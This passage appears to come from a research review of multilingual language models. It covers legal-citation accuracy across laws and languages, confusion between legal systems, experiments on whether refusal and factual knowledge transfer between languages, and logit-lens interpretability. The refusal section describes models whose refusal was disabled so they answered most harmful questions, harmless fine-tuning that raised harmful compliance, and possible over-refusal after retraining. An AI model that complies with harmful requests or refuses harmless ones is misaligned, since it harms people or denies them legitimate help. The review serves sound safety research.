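Accuracy differed by 47 to 60 points between the two laws, but only by 5 to 11 points between the two languages, and the language difference did not always favor the same language. The language figures average over both laws, so the effect on one law could be larger. If GPT-OSS was equally accurate about the GDPR in both languages, its nine-point advantage in Arabic would amount to roughly 18 points on the Saudi law alone, which is still less than a third of the difference between the laws.

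The models could answer questions about the GDPR's articles in Arabic, even though Arabic isn't one of the 24 European Union languages in which the law has official versions. Asking about the Saudi law in Arabic, the language of its official text, didn't reliably improve the answers. This fits the exposure account if models can use what they learned from text in one language to answer in another. People have written far more about the GDPR than they have about the newer Saudi law in any language. With only two laws, the comparison can't separate the effect of a law's location from the effects of its age or fame.

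The format may also understate the effect of language. Most of the answers are numbers, which are easy to write in either language, so the wording account predicts a small language effect here too. Explaining a tenant's rights in Arabic might be harder than naming the right article. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), which tested Llama and Gemini on several kinds of legal task, reports that results were generally more stable in English, though not always more accurate. Models also tended to do better in languages whose sentence structure is closer to English.

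On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong Saudi citations were within three articles of the correct one. Such mistakes are hard for a non-lawyer to spot, because the cited article exists and belongs to the right law. The wrong citations didn't come from confusing the Saudi law with the GDPR. Some questions asked for the Saudi article on a right that only the GDPR contains, such as the right to move one's data to another company, and no model gave the GDPR's article number in any of 15 such cases.

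The Saudi statute leaves some deadlines to separate regulations, including the 72 hours an organisation has to report a data breach. In six of nine answers to questions about such deadlines, a model wrongly cited an article of the statute. The models' confidence estimates were of little use for spotting fabricated citations, since the models rated more than nine in ten of them at 80% or higher.

Alrajeh planned 720 answers but collected only 372 before reaching the limits of free services. Only 55 of these came from Gemini, so its 40% on direct questions about the Saudi law is probably based on about ten answers. The gap between the laws is too large and too consistent to be explained by the small sample. But these were free or openly available models without web search, and the strongest models of late 2026 may answer questions about the Saudi law more accurately. A model that gives the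 wrong article number may also still state the rule correctly.

### The same legal problem in different places

Differences between places also appear when the language stays the same. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit to remove any indication of place. A typical request asks how long a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit. They then asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in English, to solve each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The model had to identify and summarise a relevant law, and qualified lawyers compared the summary with the law's actual text.

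The summaries contained errors in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Many of these errors were minor, such as an answer about deposits that correctly gave California's limit of 21 days but cited the wrong subsection. The rates for major errors, the ones most likely to harm someone, were 24%, 37% and 46%, a larger relative difference between the cities.

Results within Australia suggest that models are more accurate about laws they saw more of in training. The models cited the Fair Work Act, a national law, 33 times and made an error in 39% of those cases. They cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, a state, 32 times and made an error every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the law of small jurisdictions because people write less about it. Population can't be the whole explanation, since far more people live under English law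 than under Californian law.

The way the law is organised may also contribute. California puts many of its rules into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London. The problems may also favour American law, because they came from a forum with mainly American users and still reflect the problems Americans tend to have, even with words such as "DMV" removed.

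Curran and colleagues also found that a model's consistency predicted its errors better than its stated confidence did. They asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer appeared word for word. The more often a model repeated an answer, the less often it was wrong. A chatbot could use this measure to decide when to search for the official text, although asking ten times costs more.

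None of these tests covers one country's everyday rules in more than one language. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with 22,066 questions about British public services based on the government's website. It tests 11 models only in English and finds that they rarely abstain. The website also publishes material in Welsh. Asking the same questions in Welsh would show how much accuracy depends on language, with the country and official source unchanged.

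### Telling legal systems apart

A model may have learned the rules of several countries and still mix them up. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with legal problems whose answers differ between China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Chinese law may require a guardian to approve the contract afterwards, California law may let the teenager cancel it, and German law may require a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

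The test has three kinds of question. In the simplest, the model must give the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction. In another, it must choose the correct set of conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the hardest, it must match each jurisdiction with its conclusion from a list, and the answer counts only if all three matches are correct.

| Model | One named jurisdiction | Choosing a complete set | Matching all three |
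|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

The local-answer account predicts that naming the place helps if the model knows the local rule, and the near-perfect scores for one named jurisdiction support this. The condition matters for smaller models such as Qwen3 8B, which was right 94.8% of the time about Chinese law and 89.6% about Californian law, but only 57.1% about German law.

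Yang and colleagues selected questions in a way that inflates the easier scores. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and cited consistent legal sources, which would often have excluded questions that strong models find difficult.

The low matching scores are puzzling because GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than half of the matching questions, even though they are close successors to two of the models that had to agree in the same check. Legal reviewers could revise questions after the check, which may partly explain the low scores. The answer format or scoring may also have contributed. The results are reasonable evidence that some models confuse legal systems when several possible conclusions appear together, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would confuse German and Californian law when a user in Munich asks an ordinary question.

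Citations were flawed even when the conclusion was right. On questions about one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary citations. The low scores Alrajeh reported for the Saudi law may therefore overstate how often a model would get the rule itself wrong.

### Asking users where they are

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when the answer depends on it, or make clear which places the answer covers. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025) built a system that asks users to choose their location so that it can find the applicable law, then asks about any other missing facts before giving advice.

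General-purpose models ask fewer questions than a good lawyer would. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients in cases under Chinese and American law. The best model, GPT-5.5, asked roughly 58% of the follow-up questions that legal experts considered necessary, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked roughly 36%. Most of these questions concerned the facts of a dispute. Asking which country a user is in should be much easier, because a model can learn to do that without knowing any country's law.

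Each extra question takes the user time, and Wang and Suresh point out that newcomers may not know the official terms they need in order to reply. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), lawyers reviewed conversations in which chatbots gave advice on American law. They faulted the chatbots for not asking for essential facts and for requesting unnecessary sensitive information. An undocumented migrant might reasonably hesitate to type a home address, which questions about national income tax or rent don't require. The country may be enough for the tax question, while the rent question may require the state or city.

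People may check an answer less carefully after a chatbot has asked them a question. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Those people were more satisfied, but they reviewed each answer for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the answers that broke a stated requirement of the task, compared with 39% for the others.

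People who had answered the assistant's questions were most likely to miss errors on the subjects it had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with such an error and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. The tasks didn't involve law, but the same effect could be harmful in legal answers. A person who has just told a chatbot they live in Canada may assume every rule in the reply is Canadian, and be less likely to notice an American one.

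Telling a model the user's location can also make it more likely to give specific advice. Escher and colleagues tested 23 models on situations from 65 American court cases, with and without the user's location. With the location, 21 of the 23 were more likely to apply the law to the user's situation instead of giving general information, typically by about four percentage points. This helps if the model gets the local law right. Otherwise, the user may get a specific but wrong answer where a vague one would have been harmless. For example, naming Saudi Arabia rules out an answer based on European law, but a user in Riyadh may still get a confident citation to the wrong Saudi article.

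When a legal answer depends on where the user lives, a model can state the location it is assuming, which takes the user less effort than answering a question first. In an example from Escher and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Pro began its answer to a question about resigning from a job with "Assuming you're in California". A reader in Texas can see the mistake at once and correct it, and a reader in California can use the answer immediately. Stating the assumption seems better than asking when the model has a good clue to the location and a mistake would be easy to undo. When a deadline or someone's right to stay in a country is at stake, getting the location right is worth the extra question. The model still has to get the law right in both cases, and Alrajeh recommends that software check every cited article against the official text before the user sees it.

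## Training experiments: what carries over from one language to another

Tests of finished models rarely show which training data led to an answer. A model that refuses a harmful request in Polish may have learned to do so from English examples or from Polish ones, and developers seldom publish their training data. In a training experiment, researchers choose the training material in one language and measure what changes in another. If they also train a comparison model without that material, they can tell which changes it caused.

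### English examples against toxic text

Previous studies had found that English safety training gave limited protection against harmful requests in other languages. In an early success, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) got much better transfer by training models to avoid toxic text, such as insults and threats (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*).

The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that teaches a model to favour the preferred text in each pair. All 24,576 pairs were in English. Before and after training, the models continued toxic openings in 17 languages, 25 times each, and a classifier checked whether any of the 25 continuations was toxic. mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation 46.8% of the time before training and 3.9% afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 64.2%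 to 20.1%. The researchers adjusted less than 2% of the larger models' parameters, which may be why they improved less.

In mGPT, toxicity fell most in languages such as Spanish and Dutch, where the model represents a sentence in much the same way as its English translation. It fell least in languages such as Hindi, Korean and Czech. The correlation between this similarity and the drop in toxicity was 0.73.

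The models only had to continue an offensive sentence inoffensively, which is probably easier than recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The classifier also covered no low-resource languages. Even so, the experiment shows that training in English alone can change a model's general disposition in many languages.

### Retraining refusal in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on refusal. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in which other developers had disabled refusal by removing the refusal direction. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 59.4% of harmful questions, and the 70B model did so for 67.9%.

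The researchers then retrained the models with DPO on their own dataset, RefusEU. It has 2,889 harmful training questions in each of 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a harmful answer. Language models wrote all of this text. In a manual check of 100 items per language, every preferred answer was a genuine refusal. A separate test set has 1,400 questions per language.

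The table shows the average share of harmful answers after training on different mixes of languages. The better-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though all six have far more digital text than a language such as Twi.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, other six | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, other six |
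|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Better-resourced six | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that English-only training is insufficient, and the results for the 70B model support this. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of questions in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. But the 8B model gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training, with an average of 2.5% across the 12 languages, than after training in all of them, with 3.5%. The 70B model may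 also have improved partly because the 12-language training set had 12 times as many examples.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. Refusal carried over much better from English to other languages than from other languages to English. After training in English, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of questions in Latvian. After training in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35.0% of questions in English and 8.1% in Latvian, so the English examples reduced harmful answers in Latvian more than the Latvian examples did. English training also worked better than training in the language itself for six of the other ten languages, including Polish, Spanish and Lithuanian.

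English may have worked so well because Meta had already trained the original models to refuse, and removing one direction to produce the starting models may have left much of that training in place. A few thousand English examples could then have reactivated a tendency to refuse that the models already had in several languages, rather than creating one in English that spread to the others.

Recovery can't be the whole explanation, though. The original Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals intact, gave harmful answers to 34.6% of the questions in Latvian and 33.7% in Slovenian. After English-only retraining, the rates were 6.2% and 2.1%.

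The retrained model may also have become too ready to refuse harmless requests. RefusEU contains only harmful questions, and the paper gives no over-refusal rate. The researchers also tested the models on 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence. The 8B models lost more fluency and correctness in the less-resourced languages, but a low score could reflect either a refusal or poor writing.

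The models' general knowledge hardly changed. The average Global-MMLU score went from 52.4% to between 52.0% and 52.4% for the 8B model, and from 73.0% to between 72.7% and 72.9% for the 70B model. Preference training can therefore change refusal by more than 50 percentage points with almost no effect on exam knowledge, which fits the idea that a model's tendency to refuse is separate from what it knows.

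Retraining made the 8B model less likely to answer in the user's language. Before retraining, it answered Slovak questions in Slovak about 74% of the time. After English-only training, it did so 23% of the time, and it answered German questions in German only 45% of the time. The most extreme case was the model trained in French, which gave harmful answers to only 1.4% of Slovenian questions but wrote just 3.4% of its answers in Slovenian. Much of the apparent transfer of refusal to Slovenian was therefore the model refusing in another language. Such refusals are safe, but they may be useless to someone who needs to know why the model won't help. The 70B model nearly always answered in the user's language, so its refusals are better evidence of transfer.

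### Translated safety examples and harmless ones

Translated examples helped a very small model more than English ones did. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026) describes a five-week project run by BlueDot, which offers AI safety courses. Al Sahili trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. The roughly 1,000 original examples each contained a request, some reasoning about safety and an answer. She tested the model in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, and an automatic judge calculated a safety rate, where 1 means every answer was safe.

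On one test, the rate was 0.570 before training, 0.754 after English-only training, 0.832 when the requests were translated, and 0.842 when the reasoning was translated too. On the other test, the corresponding rates were 0.374, 0.660, 0.805 and 0.826. English-only training produced about two-thirds of the total improvement on each test.

The experiment covers one small model, and Al Sahili doesn't say whether the translated training sets were the same size as the English one. The difference between 0.832 and 0.842 is too small to establish that translating the reasoning helps. Like the results for Llama 70B, the experiment does suggest that English examples can produce much, but not all, of the improvement in other languages.

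Refusal can also weaken in one language while strengthening in another. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless exchanges, in English or in one of eight translations. Such training often makes models more willing to answer harmful requests, even though none of the examples concern safety. The difference in effect between languages suggests that refusal is not a single tendency shared equally by all of them.

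After training on the Portuguese examples, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training Gemma in languages other than English generally made it comply less often with harmful requests in English. Llama 3.2 3B complied more often in English after training in any of the nine languages, but it complied more often in the language it was trained in for only four of them.

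Compliance usually started lower outside English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the later increase could have come from the models getting better at the language. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that refusal is a single mechanism that every language controls equally.

### Editing a fact in English

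The earliest factual experiment changed single facts inside a trained model. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) began by measuring how similarly a model answers in two languages. They gave models questions such as where Steve Jobs worked, each with about ten possible answers, and ranked the answers by the probability the model assigned to each.

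Their measure, RankC, compares the two rankings. For a question with *N* possible answers, it uses these two quantities at each position *j* from 1 to *N*:

- Overlap at *j* = the share of the top *j* answers that appear in the top *j* in both languages
- Weight at *j* = e^(*N* − *j*) divided by the sum of e^(*N* − *k*) for every *k* from 1 to *N*

The score for a question is the weighted sum of its overlaps, and RankC is the average score over all questions. With three possible answers, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a model ranks Apple, Google and Nintendo in that order in English, but swaps Apple and Google in Greek. The overlaps are 0, 1 and 1, so the score is about 0.33. If the model instead kept Apple first and swapped the other two, the overlaps would be 1, 0.5 and 1, and the score would be about 0.88.

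RankC doesn't measure whether the top answer is correct, so shared mistakes raise it. Unrelated rankings would also score above zero, about 16% on average with ten possible answers, which makes the 25% average for BLOOM 3B look even weaker. Oji and colleagues also report a score called RankC, but they describe it as a Spearman correlation, which averages zero for unrelated rankings, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

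Consistency was highest between languages that share many tokens. Larger models were only slightly more consistent. A fivefold increase in BLOOM's size raised average consistency by 2%.

Qi and colleagues then used a method that edits a model's parameters to replace one fact with another. They made the edit in English, changing BLOOM 3B's answer about Steve Jobs from Apple to Microsoft. They expressed the model's scores for the two companies as shares that add up to 1. Microsoft's share rose from 0.05 to 0.81 in English. After the edit, it was 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but only 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek. The other five edits followed the same pattern.

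The researchers chose names that are spelled identically in all five languages, so trouble writing "Microsoft" in Greek can't explain the result. This counts against the wording account, at least for these facts. However, BLOOM's official training languages include Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek, so the model may have understood those two poorly. Six edits to one small model also can't show how often facts carry over to other languages when a model learns them from ordinary text.

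### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji and colleagues tested this with ordinary text by controlling the Persian text a model was trained on. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and computer code. They then chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. Of these, 386 are about subjects known around the world and 114 are about subjects rooted in Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world.

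Next, they prepared several versions of a large collection of Persian web text. In the most important one, they deleted every sentence that mentioned any of the chosen subjects, including under variant spellings. They then continued training a copy of the English model on each version, mixing in some English text so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned.

Finally, they gave each model the right answer and four wrong ones for every fact. They put each answer into a Persian sentence and counted the sentence to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. The hard wrong answers were plausible alternatives, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian poet, and the easy ones were random answers to questions of the same type. The table gives the share of facts each model got right in Persian.

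| Persian training text | Text removed | Hard options | Easy options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences with the subject replaced by neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

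The English model scored 26.0% without having learned any Persian, which is a better baseline than the 20% expected from guessing. Training on the full Persian text raised accuracy to 46.6%, or 103 more correct answers out of 500 than the baseline. When the training text contained no Persian sentences about the subjects, accuracy reached only 32.4%, or 32 more correct answers than the baseline.

Deleting 8.5% of the training text could harm a model for reasons unrelated to the facts. To test this, the researchers trained another copy on text with random sentences removed, keeping every sentence that mentioned a chosen subject or answer. That copy scored 47.2%, about the same as the one trained on the full text, so the missing facts caused the fall in accuracy.

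The deletions also removed the subjects' names. A model that has never seen "Einstein" in Persian script may fail to recognise him, even if it could otherwise use what it learned in English. To check this, Oji and colleagues put the names back in sentences that contained no information about the facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Familiarity with the spelling evidently wasn't enough to restore accuracy, although repeating similar filler sentences may itself have lowered it.

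Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left accuracy at 40.0%. A model can still learn a fact from neighbouring sentences, for example if one introduces Einstein and the next says that he died in Princeton. Studies that delete only direct statements of a fact could therefore mistake such learning for transfer from English.

Some knowledge did transfer from English to Persian. The model trained without the subjects was right in Persian 39.9% of the time when it was right in English, and 24.4% of the time when it was wrong in English. For the English model, these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the facts it knew in English weren't simply easier to guess in Persian.

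English also seems to help in a way that these deletions don't measure. A model trained only on the full Persian text scored 35.0% on the hard options, while the model trained first on English and then on the same Persian text scored 46.6%. The second model may have carried over more facts from English, or its earlier training may have made it better at learning facts from Persian.

Easy options exaggerate transfer because a model can often rule out the wrong ones without knowing the fact. If only one of five cities is in Iran, it is a good guess for an Iranian poet's birthplace. This mattered most for the Persian-related facts. The English model had never been trained on Persian, but of the Persian-related facts it got right in English, it chose the right answer in Persian for 44.2% with easy options and 29.2% with hard ones.

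### How often the facts appeared in English

General facts transferred better than Persian-related ones. Of the facts it answered correctly in English, the model trained without the subjects also answered 41.5% of the general ones and 25.0% of the Persian-related ones correctly in Persian. The subjects of the two groups were about equally common in the original Persian text, but in English the median count was 196,000 for general subjects and 284 for Persian-related ones.

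Transfer was greater for subjects mentioned more often in English. It was close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and between 46% and 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, the model scored only 51%, compared with 82% for the model trained on the full Persian text.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks because the model had almost no knowledge of the Persian-related subjects to carry over. In English, it got only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts right (21.1%), about what guessing would give, and it got six of those 24 right in Persian (25.0%). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well such facts would transfer if a model had learned them in English.

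This still supports the exposure account. If English text rarely mentions a Persian poet, a model can't make up for missing Persian text by drawing on English. But the experiment used one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts. Transfer might be much better between English and Spanish, or in a model a hundred times larger.

### What an English mention is worth in another language

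Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested other languages and a larger model. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 pretraining documents in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other, and the experiment covered every combination.

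They then estimated how much each extra document raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions. If one Arabic document raises accuracy in Arabic by *a* and one English document raises it by *b*, the English document's score is 100 × *b*/*a* percent. A score of 100% means the English document helps as much as the Arabic one, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. They averaged the scores for both directions.

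For English and Arabic, the score was 0.9% in a 360-million-parameter model, so about 110 documents in one language were worth one in the other. It rose to 5.9%, or about 17 documents, in a 7-billion-parameter model. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% in the smaller model. These estimates assume that each document adds equally to accuracy, but the benefit of each additional document shrinks as the count grows.

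To find out why transfer was so weak, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that had the same words and grammar but shared no tokens. The transfer score was −2.6% in the smaller model and −1.5% in the larger one, which amounts to no transfer. Separate tokens were therefore enough to stop facts from spreading between the copies, even without any difference in grammar or culture.

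They also replaced each Arabic word with an English word of similar meaning before training, but kept the Arabic word order. This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same change to Russian raised its score from 1.9% to 23.3%. Sharing tokens helped considerably, but most of the value of an English document was still lost.

These low scores are compatible with the better transfer of famous facts into Persian. At rates between 0.9% and 5.9%, 196,000 English mentions would be equivalent to roughly 1,800 to 11,600 Persian ones, and 284 would be equivalent to between 3 and 17. This illustration is rough because it applies the Arabic rates to Persian and treats every mention of a subject as a statement of the fact. But it shows how a model could appear to share famous facts across languages even when little of what it learns from each mention carries over.

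*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) describes small models that learned the same facts in two invented languages. In some set-ups, a model eventually answered every cross-language test question correctly. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, even though its accuracy on cities was perfect within each language. High accuracy in both languages therefore doesn't show that a model can transfer facts between them.

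An experiment with a much larger model is less informative. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, continued training Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. Accuracy on a test of Korean knowledge hardly changed in either Korean or English. The statements didn't directly concern the test questions, so the model may have learned nothing that could have improved its English answers. Training on English translations of the statements raised English accuracy from 62.8% to 64.6% but lowered Korean accuracy from 65.5% to 64.3%. Adding "Let's think in Korean" to the original statements raised English accuracy almost as much, to 64.5%, so some of the gain may come from better access to what the model already knew.

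### Comparing refusal and facts fairly

The experiments differ in almost every respect, so the large contrast between their results is hard to interpret. After English-only training, Llama 70B refused most harmful questions in 11 other languages, while in the Persian experiment, most facts a model knew in English didn't carry over.

| | RefusEU | Persian experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.57 billion |
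| Earlier training in the other languages | Extensive, including some refusals | None |
| Scripts | Latin only | Latin and Persian |
| What the model learned in English | One kind of response | Hundreds of separate facts |
| What counts as success | Any harmless answer, in any language | One right answer out of five |

Most of these differences favour refusal. Size is a partial exception, because English-only training left more harmful answers in the 70B model than in the 8B one. Gemma's Portuguese results also show that refusal doesn't always spread evenly. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the contrast, but it can't show how large the contrast would be if researchers tested refusal and factual reliability in the same way.

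A fairer experiment would teach the same model refusals and facts that are equally specific. Researchers could invent several hundred substances, half of them dangerous, with names that don't reveal which ones are. They would start with a pretrained model that had no safety training. Using only English, they would train it to refuse familiar harmful requests, such as ones about bombs, and requests for help using the dangerous invented substances. They would also teach it other facts about the substances, such as where each one is made.

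They could then test all of this in languages that differ in script and in the amount of available text, such as Spanish, Russian, Persian and Yoruba. A refusal would count only if the model also helped with a similar harmless request, so a model that refused everything would earn no credit. Neuwinger and colleagues have already built such pairs of harmful and harmless requests for familiar harms in 44 languages. Following Gaber and colleagues, researchers could also vary the number of training examples in each language to calculate the value of an English example for both refusals and facts.

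The exposure account predicts that refusals of familiar harms would transfer widely across languages, while refusals involving invented substances would transfer as poorly as other facts about those substances. Neuwinger and colleagues similarly argue that refusals of harms specific to one culture depend on a model's knowledge.

If the wording account is right, even the refusals involving invented substances should carry over well to other languages, because the model only has to apologise. The model should also do much better when answering a yes-or-no question about where a substance is made than when writing the name of the place. If refusals and facts carry over equally well under these conditions, the contrast between the existing experiments would be due more to their models, languages and scoring than to any difference between refusing and remembering.

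## Measurements inside the model: where recall of a fact fails

When a model names the wrong capital of Canada in Chinese, the wording account predicts that it retrieved "Ottawa" but failed to write it, while the exposure account predicts that it never retrieved "Ottawa". The model's activations can help show which happened.

### English words on the way to a Chinese answer

Most of this work uses the logit lens, a method that a blogger called Nostalgebraist described in 2020. A model normally turns only its last activation into a prediction. It has a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it compares the activation with each list:

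- Score of a token = each number in the activation times the matching number in the token's list, all added up
- Probability of a token = e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Activations have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the model's final output steps to an earlier layer and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to three Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur", so the next token should be the Chinese word for "flower". In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, although the task did not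 require English. The probability of the Chinese word overtook it later and rose steeply in the last five layers.

This looks as if the model translates into English, solves the problem and translates back. Wendler and colleagues prefer a weaker reading, in which the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The lens can only return tokens, so even a concept that belongs to no language will show up as the nearest word. Results from BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, support this reading. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang and colleagues found that its middle layers produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other European words.

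### Testing a shared concept by replacing it

A word that appears in a middle layer could be a by-product with no effect on the answer. Anthropic tested this in its work on the opposite of "small" by changing the model's activations. In the full paper, on its research site Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic breaks Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept. Some features represented the operation (finding an opposite), some the word "small", and others the language.

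The researchers could replace each group of features separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question, whether English, French or Chinese. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

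The sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. English was also the default for output. The shared features for "large" tended to raise the probability of the English word directly, while producing the French or Chinese word depended more on extra features specific to that language.

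The researchers had to use about four to six times the features' natural strength to make the synonym replacement work, which suggests they hadn't found everything involved. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. A model can also learn the opposite of "small" from almost any large body of text in any of the three languages, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare facts.

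Newer studies have extended these tests. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that four models use the same mechanisms for grammar across 15 languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) studies how concepts shared across languages develop during training. It describes a three-stage picture that several groups now use, in which early layers turn the input into shared concepts, middle layers process them, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language.

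### One fact, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues used this picture to find out where factual answers go wrong. They built KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 kinds of fact such as capitals, religions and manufacturers. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM 560M in seven. Every question ended with a phrase meaning "The answer is:" so that the model would give the answer next.

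The researchers graded the whole answer rather than only its first token, because a wrong answer can begin with the same token as the right one. In Chinese, for example, "South America" and "Antarctica" begin with the same token. BLOOM placed the Vinson Massif, an Antarctic mountain range, in South America, and a check of the first token alone would have counted that answer as correct.

At each layer, the researchers used the lens to rank the right answer among all tokens, both in English and in the language of the question. They also compared activations between languages to see what each layer represented. If a question about Canada's capital in English and one about Spain's capital in Chinese produce similar activations, but a question about Spain's official language produces different ones, the layer probably represents the kind of fact requested. When the activations for the two capitals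 differ, but the question about Canada's capital still produces similar activations in both languages, the layer has begun to represent the particular answer.

The table applies the results to a question in Chinese about the capital of Canada. The layer numbers are approximate averages for Llama 2 7B over many facts.

| Layers (of 32) | When recall succeeds | When recall fails |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | The model processes the kind of fact, a capital | The same |
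| 12 to 28 | "Ottawa" rises towards the top in English | The same |
| 28 to 32 | The Chinese name for Ottawa comes out on top | The Chinese name for Toronto comes out on top |

Llama 2 followed the right-hand column and answered "Toronto". The averages for both models showed the same pattern. The right answer rose in the middle layers even when the final answer was wrong, and a wrong answer in the language of the question overtook it near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly when they switch from shared concepts to the target language.

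This is good evidence that such failures happen, but an average rank doesn't show how many errors happen this way. The researchers also set out to explain errors on questions that the model answered correctly in English, so they didn't focus on facts it could recall only in Chinese or not at all.

A failure in the last layers also does not rule out the exposure account. Toronto is Canada's largest city, and Chinese text may mention Canada with Toronto more often than with Ottawa. The last layers could then favour "Toronto" because of this pattern in Chinese text, even though the model could spell "Ottawa".

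### How often the last step is to blame

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted the two kinds of error in Llama 3.2 3B. Their questions cover ten kinds of fact in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. For every 1,000 questions, their percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right final answer | 213 |
| Right answer in English in the middle layers, wrong final answer | 171 |
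| No right answer in English in the middle layers, wrong final answer | 616 |

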